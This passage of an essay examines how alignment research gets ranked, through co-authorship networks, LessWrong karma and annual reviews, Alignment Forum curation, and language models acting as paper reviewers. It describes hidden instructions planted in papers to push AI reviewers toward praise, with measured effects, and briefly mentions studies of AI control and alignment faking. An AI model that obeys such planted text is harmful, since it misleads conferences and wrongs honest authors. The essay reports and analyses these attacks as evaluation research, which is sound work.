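Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship to measure how closed the field is. They sorted authors into a safety camp and an ethics camp, which studies harms such as biased decisions. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. If they had chosen partners regardless of camp, roughly half of collaborations would have been.

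The method produces part of this gap. It labels authors by their papers, and co-authors share papers, so two people who have published only with each other always get the same label. The researchers tested their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this removes the automatic match along with any real preference for one's own camp.

They also describe the links between the camps as fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths from one camp to the other, and that share falls to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. However, the share was 53% with shuffled labels, and it also fell to zero in the randomized networks. The concentration is mostly due to a few people in machine learning having a great many co-authors.

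A more convincing sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. If citations follow a similar pattern, trusted seeds drawn only from the safety camp would pass little score to ethics papers, just as SybilRank undervalues a remote community with no seed of its own.

### Votes that grow with reputation

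LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and its team also runs the Alignment Forum. Users earn karma when others vote for their posts and comments, and the more karma they have, the more their own votes count. An ordinary vote is worth one or two points. Users can also cast a "strong" vote, which is worth up to 16 points according to a list of weights by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers.

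| Karma | Points per strong vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 16 |

LessWrong karma resembles PageRank in that support from a well-supported user counts for more, but two differences affect how it can be gamed. PageRank divides a page's score among its links, while a LessWrong user can cast a thousand votes at full strength. Karma also has no trusted seeds, so accounts can raise their karma by voting for one another.

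By the weights in the table, a person with 11 accounts could bring each one to 1,000 karma with 27 comments per account, if each account gave a strong vote to everything the other ten wrote. Their combined strong votes on any other post would then be worth 66 points instead of 11. Moderators would probably notice accounts that praised only one another. The damage is also limited because the weights grow slowly, so ten times as much karma would raise the 66 points only to 99.

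### Voting again a year later

People vote on new posts just after reading them, and excitement fades, so every year LessWrong asks its users to reconsider the posts of an earlier year. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced the review of 2024's posts, explains that many of the site's subjects don't allow quick experiments that would expose a mistake.

Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and posts with at least two positive votes advance to a month of written reviews. Every post with at least one review then goes to a final vote. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses ten and strength 9 uses 45. A voter can therefore cast 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 votes of strength 4, and the 50 weaker votes have about twice the total influence. This gives voters a reason to spread their support,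 though one reader objected that only very active users have read enough posts to use all their points.

The site then weights the votes by reputation. Until the review of 2022's posts, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as other votes. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the organizers disliked that sudden jump and now multiply each vote by the value of the user's strong vote. Most longstanding users have a multiplier of eight or nine, and a few have 14.

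| Posts from | Written | Nominated | Reviewed, with a positive total | Chosen | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 | 209 | 50 | 408 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 | 196 | 50 | 363 |

In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, one writer, Joe Carlsmith, took six of the 50 places, including first.

The review can reward work that is rare at conferences. First place for 2023 went to a paper on AI control, which means getting useful work out of models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. A post arguing for "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, came 16th. Among the 2,328 conference papers on safety, a language model identified only nine on control and five on model organisms. But voters judge everything on the site, not just alignment research. A guide to interior decorating came 27th, one place ahead of a long report on whether AI systems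 might fake good behavior during training.

Readers have objected that the review looks for good posts but doesn't try to expose bad ones. One proposed an annual list of popular posts that turned out to be wrong. Another replied that anyone can find these by comparing a post's original votes with its review result. The rules also discourage criticism, because a post's first review, even a hostile one, puts the post into the final vote. The site partly addresses these objections by showing critical reviews with at least ten karma next to the winning posts, whereas a citation count or PageRank score can't show such dissent. The AI control paper, for example, appears with a link to John Wentworth's case against control research.

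The second vote is still not independent of the first. Many of the few hundred volunteers who take part presumably liked the same posts the year before, and the users with the most influence are those whom earlier voters rewarded.

### Who gets to curate

The Alignment Forum is more selective, and its members are in effect trusted seeds. In 2021 it had 50 to 100 members, who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Their votes also give a separate kind of karma. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough to become a member; existing members have to be enthusiastic about the candidate's work. Anyone else can submit a post, and the forum promised a decision within three days.

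*The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership* complained that outsiders couldn't tell how to get in. A reply explained that a member is closer to a curator than an author, so the organizers invite only people they trust who have a long record of good work. Another participant warned against looking like an old boys' club. The response was that most academic discussion is private, and that few fields let outsiders read as much of it as alignment does. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an organizer described reading a candidate's comments and asking whether they would reliably promote those comments.

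These replies justify having standards, but insularity is still a risk. If organizers invite people whose comments they would promote, they will tend to choose people who share their idea of good work. Participants in another discussion of the forum pointed out that academic machine learning researchers have different views on how to publish and on the value of theoretical work.

Critics of karma weighting make a similar objection. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that funds much alignment research, weights votes similarly. *Revisiting the karma system* argued there that concentrated karma worsens groupthink, because a few people decide what everyone else sees. Its author already had votes worth five points after writing fewer than a dozen main posts. One reader answered that the weighting keeps moderation manageable, that people with high karma generally have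 good taste, and that they seldom use strong votes to bury good posts they disagree with. The last claim is the hardest to check, because a reader who shares the voters' views will probably also agree with them about which posts are good.

### A different ranking for each reader

*EigenKarma* proposed replacing the single score with a personal one for each user. It adapted EigenTrust, a method for file-sharing networks, to start from that user's own votes. It also proposed importing people's past votes from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

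Suppose you give 60% of your votes to Ann and 40% to Ben. Ann votes only for Cara, Ben votes only for you, and Cara hasn't voted. EigenTrust's formula, with the usual damping factor of 0.85, gives Ann a score of 0.22, Cara 0.19 and Ben 0.15. Cara ranks above Ben even though you have never voted for Cara. A ring of a thousand accounts that vote for one another scores zero unless you, Ann, Ben or Cara vote for one of them.

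The proposal's supporters hoped this would isolate groups that gather around a charismatic but unreliable leader, because people with good judgment would stop voting for members of those groups. It would also isolate readers with poor judgment, who would see more of what they already like.

One reader objected that everyone can see from a public score what the community is paying attention to, and personal scores would remove that. The suggested solution was to show visitors the site as its founder or moderators would see it. That restores a common ranking but makes the moderators the restart set, so their votes would shape what everyone sees. Someone who had hoped to improve EigenKarma later called it basically abandoned.

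### Models as reviewers

A language model can find papers on a subject more easily than it can judge them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* scored each paper on how centrally it dealt with safety. The researchers also wanted to rate papers by their relevance to the risk of human extinction, but found that language models did this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

People disagree about how good papers are, which makes it hard to test a model against their judgments. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS had two separate committees judge 882 submissions. They disagreed on 23%, and one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A model that predicted one committee's decisions perfectly would have been wrong about 23% of the other's.

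In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI tested a reviewer based on GPT-4o on 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022. Its balanced accuracy, which counts accepted and rejected papers equally, was about 65%. A coin toss would score 50%, and the human committees in the NeurIPS experiment scored 66% against each other. The ICLR decisions had been public for two years, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

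Mike Thelwall, who studies research evaluation, had ChatGPT grade 51 of Thelwall's own papers 30 times each and averaged the grades. The averages had a correlation of 0.67 with Thelwall's scores when the model saw only titles and abstracts. Giving it the full text didn't help, so it was probably judging how the papers described their evidence rather than the evidence itself.

Researchers have also tried to predict what happens to a paper later.

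- Penghai Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to estimate a new paper's citation standing from its title and abstract. Its ordering of the top papers was close to the real one. But if surprising errors attract citations, a good predictor of citations will recommend them.
- In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi predicted from a paper's text whether its findings would replicate, about as well as prediction markets in which experts bet on the outcome.
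- Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed language models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with altered results. The models picked the real one 81% of the time and the experts 63%.

Luo's test comes closest to judging whether a claim is true, and the models clearly won. But it favors results that fit the existing literature, and a reader looking for new alignment research may want one that doesn't fit. Today's models are far more capable than the ones in these studies, but there is still no agreed standard for a good alignment paper. Averaging several models' opinions helps less than averaging the same number of independent opinions would, because models often make the same mistakes.

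### Instructions that only a machine reads

Authors can write for the model instead of the reader. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found instructions to AI reviewers in 17 arXiv preprints, whose authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions asked for a favorable review and were hidden from human readers in white or tiny type. One author defended this as a way to catch lazy reviewers who had a model do their work. That defense is doubtful, because a hidden request for praise helps the paper if nobody notices it.

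In December 2024, Rui Ye and colleagues had already reported that such instructions, when hidden in a paper's text, raised a model's average rating from about 5.3 to 8.0 out of 10. They also estimated that if authors manipulated 5% of the reviews at a conference, 12% of the papers in the top 30% would lose their places. The models were also easy to influence without hidden text, because they tended to repeat the minor weaknesses that authors admitted to instead of looking for worse ones.

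In 2025, Janis Keuper tested hidden instructions to language-model reviewers on 1,000 ICLR 2024 papers. Simple instructions could get every paper a recommendation to accept, but many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without them. Hidden text has more effect on models that would otherwise be critical, and only those models are useful as reviewers. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at ignoring such text.

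The organizers of the machine learning conference ICML called hidden instructions in papers scientific misconduct, even when the reviewer breaks a rule by using a model. They compared this to offering a bribe, which is wrong whether or not the reviewer is allowed to accept it. In December 2025 the steering committee of another conference, ACM MM (2025), voted on whether to reject such papers without review. The vote also covered incomplete submissions and clear cases of AI-written reviews.

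Conference organizers also use hidden text to catch reviewers who break rules against using AI. For its 2026 conference, ICML planted instructions in submissions for a model to include certain unusual phrases in its review. It then rejected hundreds of papers whose authors had agreed to review without AI but used it anyway.

A blanket ban is hard to maintain. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited authors from using language models to write text for 2026. It now allows this if authors disclose it, and is setting clearer limits on AI help in reviewing (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*).

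### Models that recommend what everyone cites

A language model can distort a ranking even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Andres Algaba and colleagues removed the references from recent machine learning papers and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to suggest the missing ones. The models' suggestions favored highly cited papers more strongly than the original references did, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the papers' age, venue and number of authors.

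If people follow these suggestions, well-cited papers gain more citations, and later models learn from reference lists that favor them even more. The web has long had the same problem, because people link to whatever already ranks high. Alignment research published as forum posts would be especially disadvantaged, since it starts with few citations. Agents that survey the literature before each experiment could miss the same work in every run.

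### What happens when papers are cheap

All three signals depend on somebody reading the work, and the number of papers is growing faster than the number of readers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

STOC's organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or more without new rules. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. Submissions rose by 50% at one related conference and 66% at another, and ICLR's rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year. If three of STOC's 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have 50 papers to read, up from 24.

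STOC made several changes as an experiment. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and authors' names are visible to reviewers. The papers are public, partly so that reviewers can give them to a language model without breaking confidentiality. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it.

Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work on camera. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI help with the slides but not an AI-generated presenter, and the video can't supply a proof that the paper lacks. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching all 1,665 would take at least 555 hours. But they may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

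The video makes submitting a paper take effort again, because an author can generate a paper in an afternoon but needs longer to learn to explain it. It tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the result is correct or important. A correct proof may also be undervalued if its author is a bad speaker. In alignment research, an author's ability to explain a claim would be weaker evidence, because readers often can't check the claim the way a mathematician checks a proof.

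Some of the other changes create new ways to influence the outcome. When names are visible, a model helping a reviewer can recognize famous authors, and Ye and colleagues found that models rated such authors' papers more highly. STOC offered authors an automated review of their drafts for 2026 and is exploring private AI tools for both authors and reviewers for 2027. If authors and reviewers get similar tools, authors can revise a paper until the tool reports no more problems, much as a spammer can test a page against a public quality classifier. STOC also requires every submission to be on arXiv, so rejected papers stay online and Google Scholar can count their references.

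ICLR's submission limits depend on an author's record. For 2027 it allows 20 papers per person, but only one from an author who has never published at a major conference in AI or a neighboring field. This makes inventing co-authors less useful, since each new name adds only one paper. But a newcomer who has done good work on forums and has two strong papers can submit only one of them, while an established researcher can submit 20 weak ones.
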